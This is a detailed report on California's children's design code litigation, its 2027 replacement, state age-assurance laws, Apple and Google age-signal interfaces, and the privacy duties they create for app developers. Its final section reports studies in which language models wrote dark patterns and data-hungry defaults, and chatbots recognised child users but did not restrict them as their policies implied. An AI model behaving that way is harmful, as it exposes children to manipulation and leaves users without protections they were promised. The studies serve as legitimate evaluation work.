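On 18 September 2023, Judge Beth Labson Freeman of the federal district court in northern California issued a preliminary injunction to block enforcement of the entire code while the case continued. She found that the provisions NetChoice had challenged probably violated the First Amendment and that the rest could not be enforced without them.

California appealed, and on 16 August 2024 the Ninth Circuit kept the injunction against the impact assessment and the provisions tied to it, but lifted most of the rest because the lower court had not carried out the *Moody* analysis.

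The impact assessment requirement failed because it made every covered business form an opinion about harmful content and give it to the state on request. Before launching a product, a business had to report whether the design could expose children to harmful or potentially harmful content. It also had to address harmful contacts, algorithms, targeted advertising, and features that prolong use, such as autoplay and notifications. It then had to write a timed plan to reduce the risks before any child used the product. Because the law required businesses to give such opinions in every application, the facial challenge succeeded even under *Moody*.

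A company may still write an impact assessment if it wants to. The injunction stops California from demanding this one.

The case then returned to Judge Freeman, and NetChoice added a broader argument. The code covers a business only if children are likely to use its product. NetChoice argued that this test is based on content, which would make every duty in the code a regulation of content.

Judge Freeman agreed, and in *Netchoice v. AG California* (2025) she blocked the whole code again on 13 March 2025. She applied strict scrutiny and found that California could protect children by vigorously enforcing existing, less restrictive laws. As a fallback, she also blocked seven provisions individually. She did not accept NetChoice's arguments that federal law overrides the code or that it interferes with interstate commerce, partly because the two sides had said little about them.

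### The ruling of March 2026

California appealed again, and on 12 March 2026 the Ninth Circuit lifted most of the second injunction.

The court rejected NetChoice's argument about which businesses the code covers. Two of the code's six indicators concern the share of users who are children, which a business can determine from audience data it often already holds, without looking at what it publishes. Other indicators, such as cartoons or advertisements for children, may well require a business to look at content. But any one indicator is enough for a business to be covered, so the definition doesn't raise the same issue for every business. NetChoice therefore needed evidence about the full range of businesses, but it had concentrated on companies that publish content.

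The court found only that NetChoice had not proved its case. It did not rule that the definition is constitutional, and NetChoice can try again with better evidence.

The court took a similar approach to age estimation. The code lets businesses choose between estimating child users' ages, with a level of certainty that suits the risks of their data practices, and giving everyone the protections meant for children. Judge Freeman had read this as a duty to decide which content suits each age. The appeals judges pointed out that the provision does not mention restricting content. A business can publish any content to everyone if it also gives everyone the children's privacy protections. The lower court had also barely discussed California's evidence of ways to estimate age without collecting more data.

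It is still unsettled whether the age estimation requirement makes businesses judge content. A business must match its estimate to the risks of its "data management practices", a phrase the impact assessment provision used alongside a list that included harmful content. If that list also applies to age estimation, a business would have to judge content before it knew how accurate its estimate should be, and NetChoice would have a reasonable First Amendment argument. The court sent this question back to Judge Freeman. The habit tracker could avoid the question by giving every user the child settings.

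### Why "best interests of children" was too vague

NetChoice did better on vagueness. The court kept the injunction against four limits on data use:

- using a child's data when the business knows, or has cause to know, that the result will be "materially detrimental" to that child's health or well-being;
- profiling a child by default;
- collecting, selling, sharing or keeping data that the service does not need;
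- using data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for.

The last three had exceptions for a business that could show a compelling reason why the practice was in the best interests of children. California argued that "best interests of children" has a settled meaning because its courts use the phrase to decide custody and guardianship cases.

The Ninth Circuit accepted that the phrase is clear in family law, but said that its meaning there depends on the facts about one child. A custody judge hears evidence about that child's circumstances before deciding the case, and California's courts avoid fixed rules for this reason. Under a design code, a business must decide in advance what is good for every child who might use its product.

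Suppose the habit tracker uses a child's history to suggest new habits. The suggestions might help a 9-year-old who forgets to take asthma medicine but harm a 15-year-old with an eating disorder who logs every meal. A judge could reach a sensible answer about either child, but the developer has to choose one default for both without knowing anything about them.

A related problem was that the law left unclear which harms were "materially detrimental". California gave clear examples, such as using a child's data to connect the child with an abuser or to recommend tobacco. The court was more concerned about whether the term covered sleep loss, distraction and hurt feelings. The wording referred to "a child", so a business with millions of young users might be liable because of one child's reaction. Requiring the business to have "reason to know" of the harm didn't settle which harms counted.

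The reasoning is persuasive for the first limit, but it has an odd result for the other three. The ban on collecting unnecessary data is fairly clear and only its exception was vague, but the court blocked both. The high-privacy default contains the same "best interests" exception, yet it remains in force because NetChoice never challenged it individually.

The ruling has no effect on the UK Children's Code. British courts can't strike down an Act of Parliament for vagueness, and the UK regulator explains the phrase through detailed guidance and 14 further standards.

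### Dark patterns and the missing grace period

The code banned businesses from using dark patterns to make children hand over unnecessary data, give up privacy protections, or do anything materially detrimental to their well-being. Only the third ban contained the vague phrase "materially detrimental", but the court left all three blocked.

The last dispute was about severability, or whether the valid parts of a law can survive without the invalid ones. The original code gave businesses 90 days to correct a violation after the attorney general notified them. The 2024 ruling had blocked this grace period because its wording depended on the impact assessment. NetChoice argued that legislators would never have passed the code without the grace period, so the rest of the code should be invalid too.

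Under California law, the test is whether legislators would have preferred the rest of the law to no law at all. Judge Freeman had relied on the order of events in August 2022, when the bill stalled without a grace period, then passed after legislators added one of 45 days and extended it to 90. The appeals court said that legislators had changed other provisions at the same time, including those on age estimation and dark patterns, so the sequence did not show which change won the votes. It left the question undecided.

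### What came into force

The duties that the court had unblocked took effect on 3 April 2026, according to *April 3 Update* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley. The code was meant to start almost two years earlier, on 1 July 2024.

California's design code has 18 numbered duties and prohibitions. *Ninth Circuit Issues Mixed Ruling on California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act* (Marmor, 2026) lists eight as in force and ten as blocked. Lawyers disagree about one of those ten, the duty to enforce a company's own published policies. Marmor says it is still blocked because California did not appeal that part of the injunction, but *April 3 Update* lists it as in force. The opinion gives some support to both views. According to a footnote, this duty was not at issue in the appeal, but the final order lifts all of the injunction except the parts on data use and dark patterns.

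Some summaries wrongly say that the ruling revived the limits on data use. A coding agent that searches the web for the code's legal status could easily repeat the mistake, so it should check the final paragraph of the opinion.

The injunction also may not protect companies outside NetChoice, because the Supreme Court restricted orders that protect people who are not parties to a case in *Trump v. CASA* (2025).

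Little seems to have happened since the case returned to the district court. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2246* (2026), an analysis for a 30 June hearing, describes the case as ongoing, and NetChoice's timeline ends with the March ruling. The 2022 code will no longer be in force after the end of December, and much of the dispute may therefore end without a final decision.

### The case for and against the code

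Both sides claimed victory in March. NetChoice said the court had agreed that a majority of the code was unconstitutional. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the decision "a critical win", according to MLex, a regulatory news service. Common Sense Media's *Statement on NetChoice v. Bonta Ruling* (2026) called it "a huge win for California kids and families" and said the ruling upheld the code's constitutionality.

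NetChoice was counting five of the six provisions at issue in the appeal, not the whole code. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns on children and media, also overstated the ruling. The court lifted most of the injunction because NetChoice lacked evidence, but it did not declare the code valid.

NetChoice argues that the code makes websites censor speech for the state. A company that faces a penalty for each affected child, under a rule it can't interpret, has good reason to remove lawful material or exclude teenagers. NetChoice also says that age checks would make companies collect sensitive documents from everyone, which would create a target for hackers. It adds that parents are better placed than officials to guide their children.

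Civil liberties groups share some of these concerns but not the industry's commercial interests. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that filed a brief in the 2026 appeal, has long argued that age checks threaten the anonymity of adults and children. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) helped represent the challengers in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), arguing that age checks deter adults from viewing lawful material. The Supreme Court upheld the Texas law at issue, which requires pornography websites to verify visitors' ages. The objection has much less force against California's code, which lets a company skip age estimation if it gives all users the protections meant for children.

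California's best argument is that most of the code regulates what companies do with data. Turning off location tracking doesn't stop anybody from speaking, and the duty to do so is the same for a taxi app and a social network. The state also pointed out that NetChoice had not individually challenged about half of the code's privacy protections.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group that filed a brief in the appeal, notes in *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* that the court objected to particular words in the data and dark-pattern provisions that failed, and did not find that the provisions burdened speech. Legislators could remove those words and keep the protections. "Best interests" would be especially easy to remove because it appeared only in exceptions. Johnson (2026), in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap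 for Future Child Safety Laws*, similarly argues that the ruling could guide future laws. Johnson advises Common Sense Media and filed its brief supporting the code.

NetChoice had the better argument on vagueness, because a small developer could not have known whether a strict streak feature was "materially detrimental" to a child who lost sleep over it. California's argument is stronger on the default settings, because a developer can tell whether a profile starts private, and a child with a private profile can still post.

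### California's new code

California followed EPIC's suggestion. Assembly Bill 2246 became law on 10 September 2026. It repeals the 2022 code and replaces it with a revised version from 1 January 2027, according to Orrick, a law firm that tracks state online safety laws.

The new text, which CalMatters publishes on its legislative tracking site, keeps the six indicators and the duties that survived in court. It drops the impact assessment, the grace period and the duty to enforce published policies. The phrase "best interests" is gone, and the limits on data use return without it:

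- **Profiling** starts off. A business may turn it on by default only if it has appropriate safeguards and the profiling is necessary either for the feature the child is using or for a child's safety, privacy or education.
- **Unnecessary data** is off limits, apart from some exceptions taken from California's general privacy law.
- **New uses of old data** are off limits too, except for purposes such as security, auditing and improving the system.
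- **Dark patterns** may not push children to hand over extra data or give up privacy protections. The vague third ban is gone.

An earlier draft banned default profiling without exception. The California Senate Judiciary Committee recorded an objection from business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, that platforms use personalisation to keep harmful material away from teenagers. The final version makes exceptions for necessary features and for safety, which partly answers that objection.

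In place of the ban on "materially detrimental" data use, a business must take reasonable steps to prevent four risks to children:

1. Physical or financial harm that the business could reasonably foresee.
2. Severe psychological or emotional harm, if the business could foresee it and a "reasonable child" would suffer it.
3. Very offensive invasions of privacy rights that the law already protects.
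4. Unlawful discrimination.

The words "severe" and "reasonable child" address the court's worry about hurt feelings and one child's unusual reaction. This duty still looks like the easiest part of the new code to attack, because reasonable people can disagree about when distress becomes severe, and preventing emotional harm may require a company to consider what content children see. The law states that it creates no duty to monitor other people's content or restrict lawful speech, but no court has tested whether that disclaimer is enough to avoid the content problem.

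The new code also has a severability clause, so if a court strikes down one provision, the others are more likely to survive. Maximum penalties double to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, and both the attorney general and public prosecutors can sue. A child can cancel contract terms that the child or a parent agreed to because of a design feature. If a confusing button in the habit tracker led a child to accept a yearly subscription, the child might be able to cancel it.

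Most web pages about California's code describe the 2022 version, and so will much of a language model's training data. An agent building an app in December 2026 should work from the new text, since it will replace the old one in less than a month.

### Maryland and South Carolina

By March 2026, NetChoice had challenged the design codes of California, Maryland and South Carolina. Maryland and South Carolina are both in the Fourth Circuit, so judges there may follow the California ruling but don't have to. A Fourth Circuit decision would bind the federal trial courts in both states.

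Maryland's code took effect in October 2024, and NetChoice sued in February 2025. The judge refused to dismiss the case in November 2025, which means only that NetChoice's claims are plausible enough to continue. In July 2026, the judge allowed NetChoice to add a claim. There is no known injunction, so companies have to comply while the case continues.

Marmor notes that Maryland's code relies on the "best interests of children", the phrase that failed in California. Maryland has a better defence because its statute defines the phrase. A company breaches the standard if it benefits itself to the detriment of children and causes one of several listed harms, such as material financial harm or severe psychological harm. California's new list of risks is very similar, so a ruling on Maryland's definition would help predict how California's list will fare in court.

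Maryland also still requires an impact assessment of whether a product is consistent with children's best interests, but it omits California's questions about harmful content. A court could find that this avoids compelled opinions about speech, or that the best-interests standard is the same question in different words.

South Carolina's code took effect in February 2026, and NetChoice challenged it within weeks. No court is known to have blocked it. EPIC says South Carolina, Vermont and Nebraska left out the terms the Ninth Circuit found vague, so NetChoice can't easily use that part of the California ruling against their codes. NetChoice could still argue that the duties in these codes regulate speech.

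### Social media laws on appeal

Appeals courts have recently tended to favour the states in cases over social media laws, although these laws mostly restrict children's access to platforms or feeds and are not general design codes. In temporary orders, the Fifth Circuit let Mississippi enforce its law in July 2025 while an appeal continued, and the Eleventh Circuit did the same for Florida that November. In June 2026, the Sixth Circuit ruled for Ohio, whose law requires a parent's consent before a child under 16 joins a social media platform. *netchoice*, a page of critical commentary by Masnick and Gellis on Techdirt, includes the objection that the judges relied on selected horror stories and ignored evidence that the effects on children are mixed. The Ohio case matters for California because NetChoice had cited the lower court's decision in its challenge to California's design code.

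The Ninth Circuit's September 2025 ruling on California's Senate Bill 976 deals most directly with product design. The law restricts feeds that select posts for children based on information about them, unless a parent consents. The court left most of the law standing but blocked a default setting that would have hidden the number of likes on posts, because a like count conveys a message. In November 2025, the court refused to rehear the case, according to NetChoice.

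Meta, Google and TikTok then tried to block the restriction on feeds, but a federal judge again refused, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*. The judge said that algorithms predicting what a user will find interesting are not protected speech. California can't require software to hide like counts for children, but an agent can still lawfully build that in.

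From 1 January 2027, another California law will keep under-16s off platforms that offer such feeds, according to Orrick. A platform can still give them accounts if it switches off the feed and other addictive features, including autoplay.

### The status of each duty

This table shows the legal position in early December 2026. The third column shows what the new California code will require, though no court has ruled on it. The last column gives examples of similar duties elsewhere. Maryland's are in force, but a court could still strike them down in NetChoice's lawsuit. South Carolina's code is also in force while NetChoice challenges it.

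| Duty | California until 31 December 2026 | California from 1 January 2027 | Similar duties elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-privacy defaults | In force | Required | In force in Maryland; in Vermont from 1 January 2027 |
| Estimate ages, or protect everyone | In force, but constitutionality undecided | Required, using age signals | Proposed rule in Vermont |
| Precise location off by default, with a sign when it is on | In force | Required | In force in Maryland |
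| Privacy information in language that suits children | In force | Required | In force in Maryland |
| Signal when someone is monitoring the child | In force | Required | |
| Tools for using privacy rights and reporting concerns | In force | Required | In force in Maryland |
| Limits on keeping data collected to estimate age | In force | Required | |
| Enforce the company's own published policies | Disputed | Dropped | |
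| Impact assessment | Blocked | Dropped | In force in Maryland |
| Profiling off by default | Blocked | Required, with exceptions | In force in Maryland |
| No unnecessary data | Blocked | Required | In force in Maryland, and under COPPA for under-13s |
| No new uses of a child's data | Blocked | Required, with exceptions | In force in Maryland |
| No data use that harms a child's well-being | Blocked | Replaced by reasonable steps against four risks | In force in Maryland, as a "best interests" duty |
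| No dark patterns | Blocked | Required for data and privacy choices | In force in Maryland |
| Like counts hidden by default (Senate Bill 976) | Blocked | Blocked | |
| Parental consent for data from under-13s (COPPA) | In force | In force | In force in every state |

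## When should software ask for or receive a user's age?

Most duties in California's design code protect only children. Under the new code, whose text CalMatters publishes, a business must therefore either estimate the age of child users, with a certainty that suits the risks of its data practices, or "apply the privacy and data protections afforded to children to all consumers". The 2022 code offered the same alternative, which helped the age estimation duty survive in the Ninth Circuit.

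The third standard of the UK code offers a similar choice. According to the ICO's *FAQs on the 15 standards of the Children’s code*, a company that could establish its users' ages may still choose not to. The official guide *Comply with the Children's code to protect children's privacy online* adds that a company unsure of its users' ages can also reduce the risk. For example, if the habit tracker drops its public leaderboard, its developer doesn't need to be as certain of users' ages.

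A California law on companion chatbots, Senate Bill 1119, gives operators the same choice starting 1 January 2027. Orrick reports that they must use the state's new age signal system or apply the law's protections to all users. The law would probably cover the habit tracker's talking pet.

An app that applies child protections to every user needs no age data. This approach works well for settings that any user can change, but badly for features that adults should have and children shouldn't, such as open chat with strangers, because the app must then either lock the feature for everyone or find out who is an adult.

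### How the methods compare

Age assurance covers any method of establishing a user's age or age range.

| Method | Data involved | Main source of error | Easy ways round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | A birth date or an age | Children who lie | Enter an earlier year |
| Age signal from a phone or app store | An age range, and sometimes how the provider established it | A false age at account set-up, or a shared device | Use a parent's phone |
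| Estimation from behaviour | A history of what the user does | New users, and adults with childlike tastes | Use an adult's account |
| Estimation from a face | A photo or video | People close to the age limit | Ask an older friend to sit for the photo |
| Identity document | A name, a birth date and often a photo | People who have no document | Borrow one, unless the check also compares faces |

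Self-declaration rarely misclassifies adults, but it fails with any child who has a reason to lie. Estimating age from behaviour requires the kind of profiling that design codes restrict, and it can't protect a child during the first session, when there is no behaviour to analyse.

Estimating age from face images has had the most systematic testing. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported in its *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (2024) that the average error on a large set of visa photographs had fallen from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 years. Newer systems may do better, but with an average error of 3.1 years, about 30% of people who have just turned 16 would pass as 18, assuming the errors follow a bell curve centered on the true age. Requiring an estimated age of at least 25 would cut that to about 1%, but about 78% of people who have just turned 22 would also fail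 and need another check.

An accuracy figure for an age-check method is hard to interpret without the age limit and pass mark used. Australia's government-commissioned Age Assurance Technology Trial found in 2025 that age checks can work but no one method suits every service.

### What a 5% error rate does

Suppose the habit tracker has 10,000 users, 10% of them children, and uses an age check that mistakes 5% of children for adults and 5% of adults for children.

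- Of the 1,000 children, the check misses 50.
- Of the 9,000 adults, it treats 450 as children.

The check labels 1,400 people as children, but almost a third of them are adults. If only 2% of users were children, it would correctly label 190 children, miss 10, and mislabel 490 adults, so adults would make up more than 70% of the people labelled as children.

The harm from these errors depends on what the app does with the label. An adult wrongly given a private profile can change it with one tap, but an adult told to fetch a parent can't use the app. The 50 missed children are in the most danger if the label was the only thing meant to keep children out of open chat.

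Making all profiles private by default would cover every child, though some of the 9,000 adults will change the setting. The age check would add a question for all 10,000 users and still leave 50 children with public profiles. For a setting this easy to change, the check isn't worth adding.

### What Apple's and Google's interfaces return

An age signal is meant to save each app from running its own age check. The phone's account system stores the user's age and sends the app only an age range.

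Apple introduced Declared Age Range with iOS 26 in September 2025. An app specifies up to three ages, such as 13, 16 and 18, and the system returns the range the user falls into. Apple's *Declared Age Range* explains that a parent can choose to share a child's range always, never, or only after being asked each time. It also warns that the information may come from the user's own declaration, and leaves legal compliance to the developer.

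The reply also includes a field showing where the age came from. According to k-ID's *Apple iOS "confirmed" age signals are now accepted*, a notice from an age assurance company, this field has had three possible values since iOS 26.5: the user declared the age, a guardian declared it, or Apple confirmed it with something like a payment card or government ID. An app that ignores this field can't tell a confirmed adult from a 14-year-old who typed a false birth date.

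Google's version, Play Age Signals, uses the ranges 0–12, 13–15, 16–17 and 18 or over unless the developer sets others. *Understand age signals responses* lists four tiers of evidence. In Tier A the user supplied the age, and in Tier B a parent or guardian manages it. Tiers C and D are based on checks such as a credit card, a selfie or an identity document, and Google returns them only where the law requires verification.

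The two interfaces use empty values differently, which could easily catch out a coding agent that ports an app from one phone to the other:

| User | Apple's reply, with limits at 13, 16 and 18 | Google's reply, with default ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 10 | A range with **no lower age** | Lower age 0, upper age 12 |
| Aged 14 | Lower age 13 | Lower age 13, upper age 15 |
| Adult | Lower age 18, no upper age | Lower age 18, no upper age |
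| Refuses to share | A "declined" reply with no range | **No lower age** and no upper age |

In an age range shared on an iPhone, a missing lower age means the user is a young child, but on Android it means the app has no age information. Code that treats a missing upper age as proof of adulthood would give adult settings to every Android user who refuses to share their age.

Sample code can mislead too. A comment in the Java example in Google's *Request age signals* suggests that a user with no age range might be a verified adult, but Google's list of responses shows verified adults with an age range starting at 18. The example in Apple's *AgeRangeService* stops if the user declines to share an age range, so the app keeps whatever settings it started with. The app should therefore start with child settings, and it can unlock adult features if it receives an adult signal reliable enough for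 the risk.

Age signals can also be out of date. PPC Land, a marketing news site, explains that Apple may keep returning the old range after a birthday until the anniversary of the original declaration, so that an app can't infer the birth date from repeated requests. Google updates its range within two to eight weeks of the birthday. Both delays make users look younger than they are, which errs on the side of protection.

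### California's Digital Age Assurance Act

California passed the Digital Age Assurance Act in October 2025 and amended it on 10 September 2026. As of late November, it was still due to take effect on 1 January 2027 (Alajaji, 2026, *New York and California Age Gating Rules Go Into Effect*).

The amended text, which appears on GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026), sets up a chain:

1. When someone sets up an account on a device, the operating system asks for the age or birth date of the device's main user. A parent answers for a child. Nobody has to prove the answer.
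2. The operating system turns the answer into one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over.
3. The developer requests the bracket when the user downloads the app and launches it.

The third step applies to anyone who owns an app in an app store. The Act does not exempt small developers or apps that children never use, so even a tax calculator has to request the signal. This narrows the choice in the design code, because a habit tracker that already gives everyone the child settings still has to request the signal if it is in an app store.

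If a user downloaded an app before 2027 and the developer has updated it since the start of 2026, the developer must also request that user's signal before 1 July 2027.

The Act appears not to cover apps that exist only as websites, as many apps built by coding agents do, because its duty applies to people with apps in a store. Such a site shouldn't request the signal as a precaution, since the Act forbids requests that no law requires. Legislators considered extending the system to browsers and websites but abandoned the plan, according to EFF (2026).

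The law is easy to misread. GovBuddy's summary says the amendment extended the definition of "application" to online services, but the enacted text does not. The design code requires businesses to estimate age under subdivision (b) of the Act's main section, which covers operating system companies. The developer's duties are in subdivision (d). The California Senate Judiciary Committee described the requirement as a reference to the Act in general, so the intention is clear enough, but an agent that looked up only subdivision (b) would miss those duties.

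The Act sets penalties of up to $2,500 per affected child for negligent violations and up to $7,500 for intentional ones. A developer who makes a good-faith effort to comply is not liable for a wrong age signal. The Act also does not impose liability when a child uses a device whose age signal describes a parent.

### What an app may keep

California's design code bars businesses from keeping data collected to estimate age for longer than the estimate requires. The Digital Age Assurance Act bars developers from requesting more than the minimum information or sharing the age signal with third parties for purposes the Act doesn't require. Google's *Play Age Signals overview* bans using the signals for advertising, marketing, profiling or analytics. Developers who break the terms can lose access or have their app removed from the store.

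The habit tracker can satisfy all of this by storing the result, such as "child settings on", and discarding the reply. It should keep the signal out of logs and crash reports, which often go to other companies.

Since May 2026, Google's advertising SDKs have accepted a tag that marks a user as a child or a teenager. If the tracker sets that tag from an age signal, it shares that age information with an advertising system, which may break both the Act and Google's terms even though the purpose is to protect the child. The developer could instead send the child tag for every user, which reveals nothing about any one of them, or leave out advertising.

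### Texas, Alabama, Utah and Louisiana

Four other states have passed app store accountability acts, which go further than California's law. These acts require the store to verify each user's age category and obtain a parent's consent before a child under 18 downloads an app or buys anything in it. Kelley Drye's *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety* contrasts the verification required by Texas and Utah with California's reliance on a stated age.

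| Law | Position in December 2026 | How it establishes age |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | In force for new accounts, with litigation continuing | The store verifies it |
| California | Starts 1 January 2027 | The account holder states it |
| Alabama | Starts 1 January 2027, for new and existing accounts | The store verifies it |
| Utah | Most of it starts 6 May 2027, for new and existing accounts | The store verifies it |
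| Louisiana | Starts 1 July 2027 | The store verifies it |

The dates for Alabama, Utah and Louisiana come from a summary by Loeb & Loeb. According to the same summary, Utah legislators removed the state's power to enforce the law after an industry group sued, leaving enforcement to private lawsuits. The group then dropped its case.

Texas has had the most litigation. A federal judge applied strict scrutiny and blocked its law in December 2025, days before it was due to start. The Fifth Circuit suspended that order while Texas appeals, finding that the state had made "a strong showing" that it was likely to succeed. On 6 July 2026 the Supreme Court declined to intervene (Associated Press, *Supreme Court won’t block Texas from enforcing law requiring age verification*, 2026). It gave no reasons, and the challenges continue in the lower courts (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court lets Texas restrict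 minors' access to app stores*, 2026). Texas can therefore enforce its law for now, but the courts have not finally decided whether it is constitutional.

For Apple accounts created in Texas since 4 June 2026, Apple always shares the user's age range with developers, and users can't turn this off. But in July 2026, developers reported in the Apple forum thread *DeclaredAgeRange API not triggering in regulated regions (Brazil, Utah)* (2026) that the interface treated a Texas test account as outside the rules. An agent should therefore test how its software behaves when no age signal arrives.

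According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, these laws also require developers to act on the age and consent information that stores send, and to notify stores of "significant changes" to an app. After such a change, a child needs a parent's consent again to keep using the app. If the client asks for open chat a year after launch, the agent should check whether adding it counts as a significant change before releasing it. Google's interface reports whether a parent has approved, declined or not yet answered, so the agent can keep chat off until the parent approves.

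### When a signal becomes knowledge

A general-audience app comes under COPPA once its operator has actual knowledge that a user is under 13. Under California's Act, a developer that receives a signal of a user's age range is deemed to know that range, even if it deliberately ignores the signal. The developer is also deemed to know it on a website where the user can log in to the same service.

California can't define "actual knowledge" in a federal statute. But the FTC already treats a company as having actual knowledge when it receives a child flag from an advertising system, and an "under 13" signal is at least as clear. Loeb & Loeb warns that requesting signals will give developers knowledge that could trigger children's privacy duties.

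A client who has never thought about children could therefore acquire COPPA duties in January because an agent added a required line of code. The signal doesn't tell the app what to do next. For each bracket, the agent has to build a response:

- **Under 13:** COPPA's consent duty applies to personal information that the app collects. The habit tracker could avoid collecting any by keeping the child's habits on the phone and switching off accounts, friends and analytics.
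- **13 to 15:** COPPA doesn't apply, but California's consent rule for selling or sharing data does. PPC Land gives a 14-year-old as an example of a user who triggers COPPA, which is wrong.
- **16 to 17:** The design codes still protect these users, and in states such as Vermont and Nebraska the signal may turn them into the "known" minors to whom a company owes its duties.
- **18 and over:** The app can offer adult features, unless it has strong evidence that the signal is wrong.

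That last exception comes from California's Act. The signal is normally the main evidence of age, but a developer must not ignore "clear and convincing" information of its own. If a mother with an adult account creates a profile in the habit tracker and labels it as her 8-year-old's, the app must treat that profile's user as an 8-year-old.

As with an SDK's child-directed flag, order matters, so the agent should request the age signal first and keep third-party code off until the reply arrives. The agent also needs a way to delete anything an older version collected from a user who turns out to be under 13.

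### Objections to age checks

People who challenged the Texas law argue that it restricts lawful speech. Under the law, an adult must prove their age before downloading a news app, and a 17-year-old needs a parent's permission to download it. EFF expects age-gating laws to create more barriers to lawful speech for adults and young people.

EPIC replies that a state can require age assurance in a way that protects privacy and respects the First Amendment. This argument is sound for California's design code, which makes age estimation optional and doesn't block anyone from reading anything. It is much weaker for the Texas law, which requires adults to pass an age check to get almost any app.

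Privacy is a more practical worry. EFF predicts more identity checks and face scans, which would increase the risk of breaches. Apple made a related argument in a 2025 paper quoted by Biometric Update: a shop that sells alcohol checks IDs, but the mall doesn't demand a birth date from people who only want to eat there. Apple has a commercial interest in keeping age checks out of its store, but the argument still holds. The Australian trial found that some age assurance companies were keeping more personal data than they needed in case regulators later asked for it.

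Age ranges partly address this objection, since an app that receives only "13 to 15" has no birth date or passport scan to lose. However, under California's Act, every store app a child launches receives that range, including many that have no use for it. A dishonest developer could use the range to find children.

Checks that rely on documents or payment cards can also exclude people who have neither. Crosley's *同意的生命週期*, a developer's guide to Apple's consent system, identifies this problem in sample code for announcing significant changes. The code blocks an adult whose age Apple hasn't confirmed until they verify their account. California's system avoids the problem by accepting a stated age, but it is easy to fool. An app can improve on the sample by giving unconfirmed adults the child settings instead of blocking them.

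### Matching the option to the product

Products should usually apply their child settings to everyone if those settings don't make the product much worse for adults. This approach suits the habit tracker as long as the tracker has no open chat. It also suits most small apps, because their developers are poorly placed to guard sensitive data. The app should request an age signal where the law requires one, but its basic protections shouldn't depend on the reply.

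A children's product such as the spelling game should also protect every user, as COPPA already requires. It must not turn the protections off when it receives a signal of "18 and over", because that signal will often mean that a child has borrowed a parent's tablet.

Asking for an age makes sense when a product would work differently for adults and children. If the client adds open chat to the habit tracker, a website version could ask a neutral age question before the chat and leave the rest of the product unchanged. Because children can lie about their age, the chat should still have reporting tools and limits on contact from strangers. On a phone, the age signal can replace the question, but the app should check how the provider established the age before relying on it.

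Products that must keep children out, such as gambling sites and dating apps, should have stronger age checks. They can estimate age from a user's face and set the pass mark well above 18, which can let most older adults through without documents, then check the identity of anyone who fails. The agent should connect the product to a specialist provider that returns only "over 18" or "not over 18", so that the client never holds the photos or documents.

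## Do coding agents build in these protections without being told?

A client who asks for a habit tracker is unlikely to mention private profiles, SDK flags or age signals, so the finished app will have them only if the agent adds them unprompted. No published experiment appears to have measured how often agents meet child-specific design duties without being told. Researchers have tested agents on similar duties, such as collecting little data, avoiding dark patterns, respecting copyright and following a project's written rules. Agents often neglected these duties when nobody mentioned them, and usually did better when given the rules.

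### What exists on children's products

Addae and colleagues propose a framework for designing children's apps that use language models, but don't show what agents build without it. *Risks & Benefits of LLMs & GenAI for Platform Integrity, Healthcare Diagnostics* (2025), a survey of AI risks, lists missing parental consent among typical violations in apps written with language models, but without giving rates.

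Audits of finished products show that child design duties are easy to miss. Researchers at the LSE and 5Rights Digital Futures for Children centre examined five generative AI tools used in British schools in the winter of 2024–25 and again in August 2025. None complied with UK data protection rules, including the Children's Code. The audit doesn't show how much of the tools' software was written by coding agents.

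One agent-built product is known to have exposed pupils' data. *The App That Looked Fine and Wasn't* (2026) describes an app on Lovable that teachers used to set exam questions. Its login code blocked legitimate users and let strangers in, which exposed 18,697 user records, some from schools. This was a security fault in a single app, so it can't show how often agents choose poor defaults.

In the closest experiment, *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026), researchers gave chatbots clues about a user's age in 1,050 trials. When the clue was explicit, the chatbots estimated the age correctly 93% to 99% of the time. With indirect clues, accuracy rose from 19% to 42% as the conversation continued. None of the chatbots blocked the users they had identified as children, although their companies' privacy policies implied that they would. A coding agent could similarly write "users are 8 to 12"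 in its plan and still leave every profile public.

### What agents build from an ordinary request

The most relevant test concerns data minimisation, the eighth standard of the UK code. In *Many a Little Makes a Mickle*, Liao and Xing (2026) asked three models and the coding tool Cursor to build 30 Android apps each. The requests described only what each app should do, such as show the weather near the user. Liao and Xing then checked the apps for ten kinds of fault, including unused permissions, sensitive data in logs and data with no expiry date.

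Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 46 risky instances across its 30 apps, GPT-5.2 and Cursor produced 57 each, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 59. Nearly half of these came from backups. Android copies an app's data to backup storage unless the developer restricts it, so an agent that writes nothing about backups commits this fault. Excluding backups, each tool still averaged about one risky instance per app. Apps from all four tools requested some permissions before the user needed them, and GPT-5.2's apps kept data with no expiry in eight cases.

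These results apply fairly well to children's products, because the UK code also covers unnecessary location access and long data retention. They are weak evidence about public profiles or open chat, which the researchers did not test. The models tested are also about a year old.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Deception at Scale*, looked for dark patterns in 1,080 online shop components, such as search panels and sign-up forms. Four models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-V3, wrote the code and had to explain their designs. People with training in interaction design found at least one dark pattern in 55.8% of the components.

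The rate of deceptive designs varied by type of component. All 72 banners advertising deals contained one, as did 96% of membership sign-up forms and 82% of account-creation forms, compared with only 6% of search panels. The sign-up forms matter most for a children's app. About two-thirds of the membership forms and half of the account-creation forms asked for personal information without offering a privacy policy. Some forms appeared over the page with no close button, so the user had to register or leave.

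The researchers defined deception broadly. About a fifth of the instances they counted involved colour, such as a red button described in the model's output as creating urgency, and regulators would probably ignore many of these. The test also covered isolated parts of shops, with no working app behind them. The 55.8% figure comes from 2025 models and may not hold for today's, because nobody appears to have repeated the test on them.

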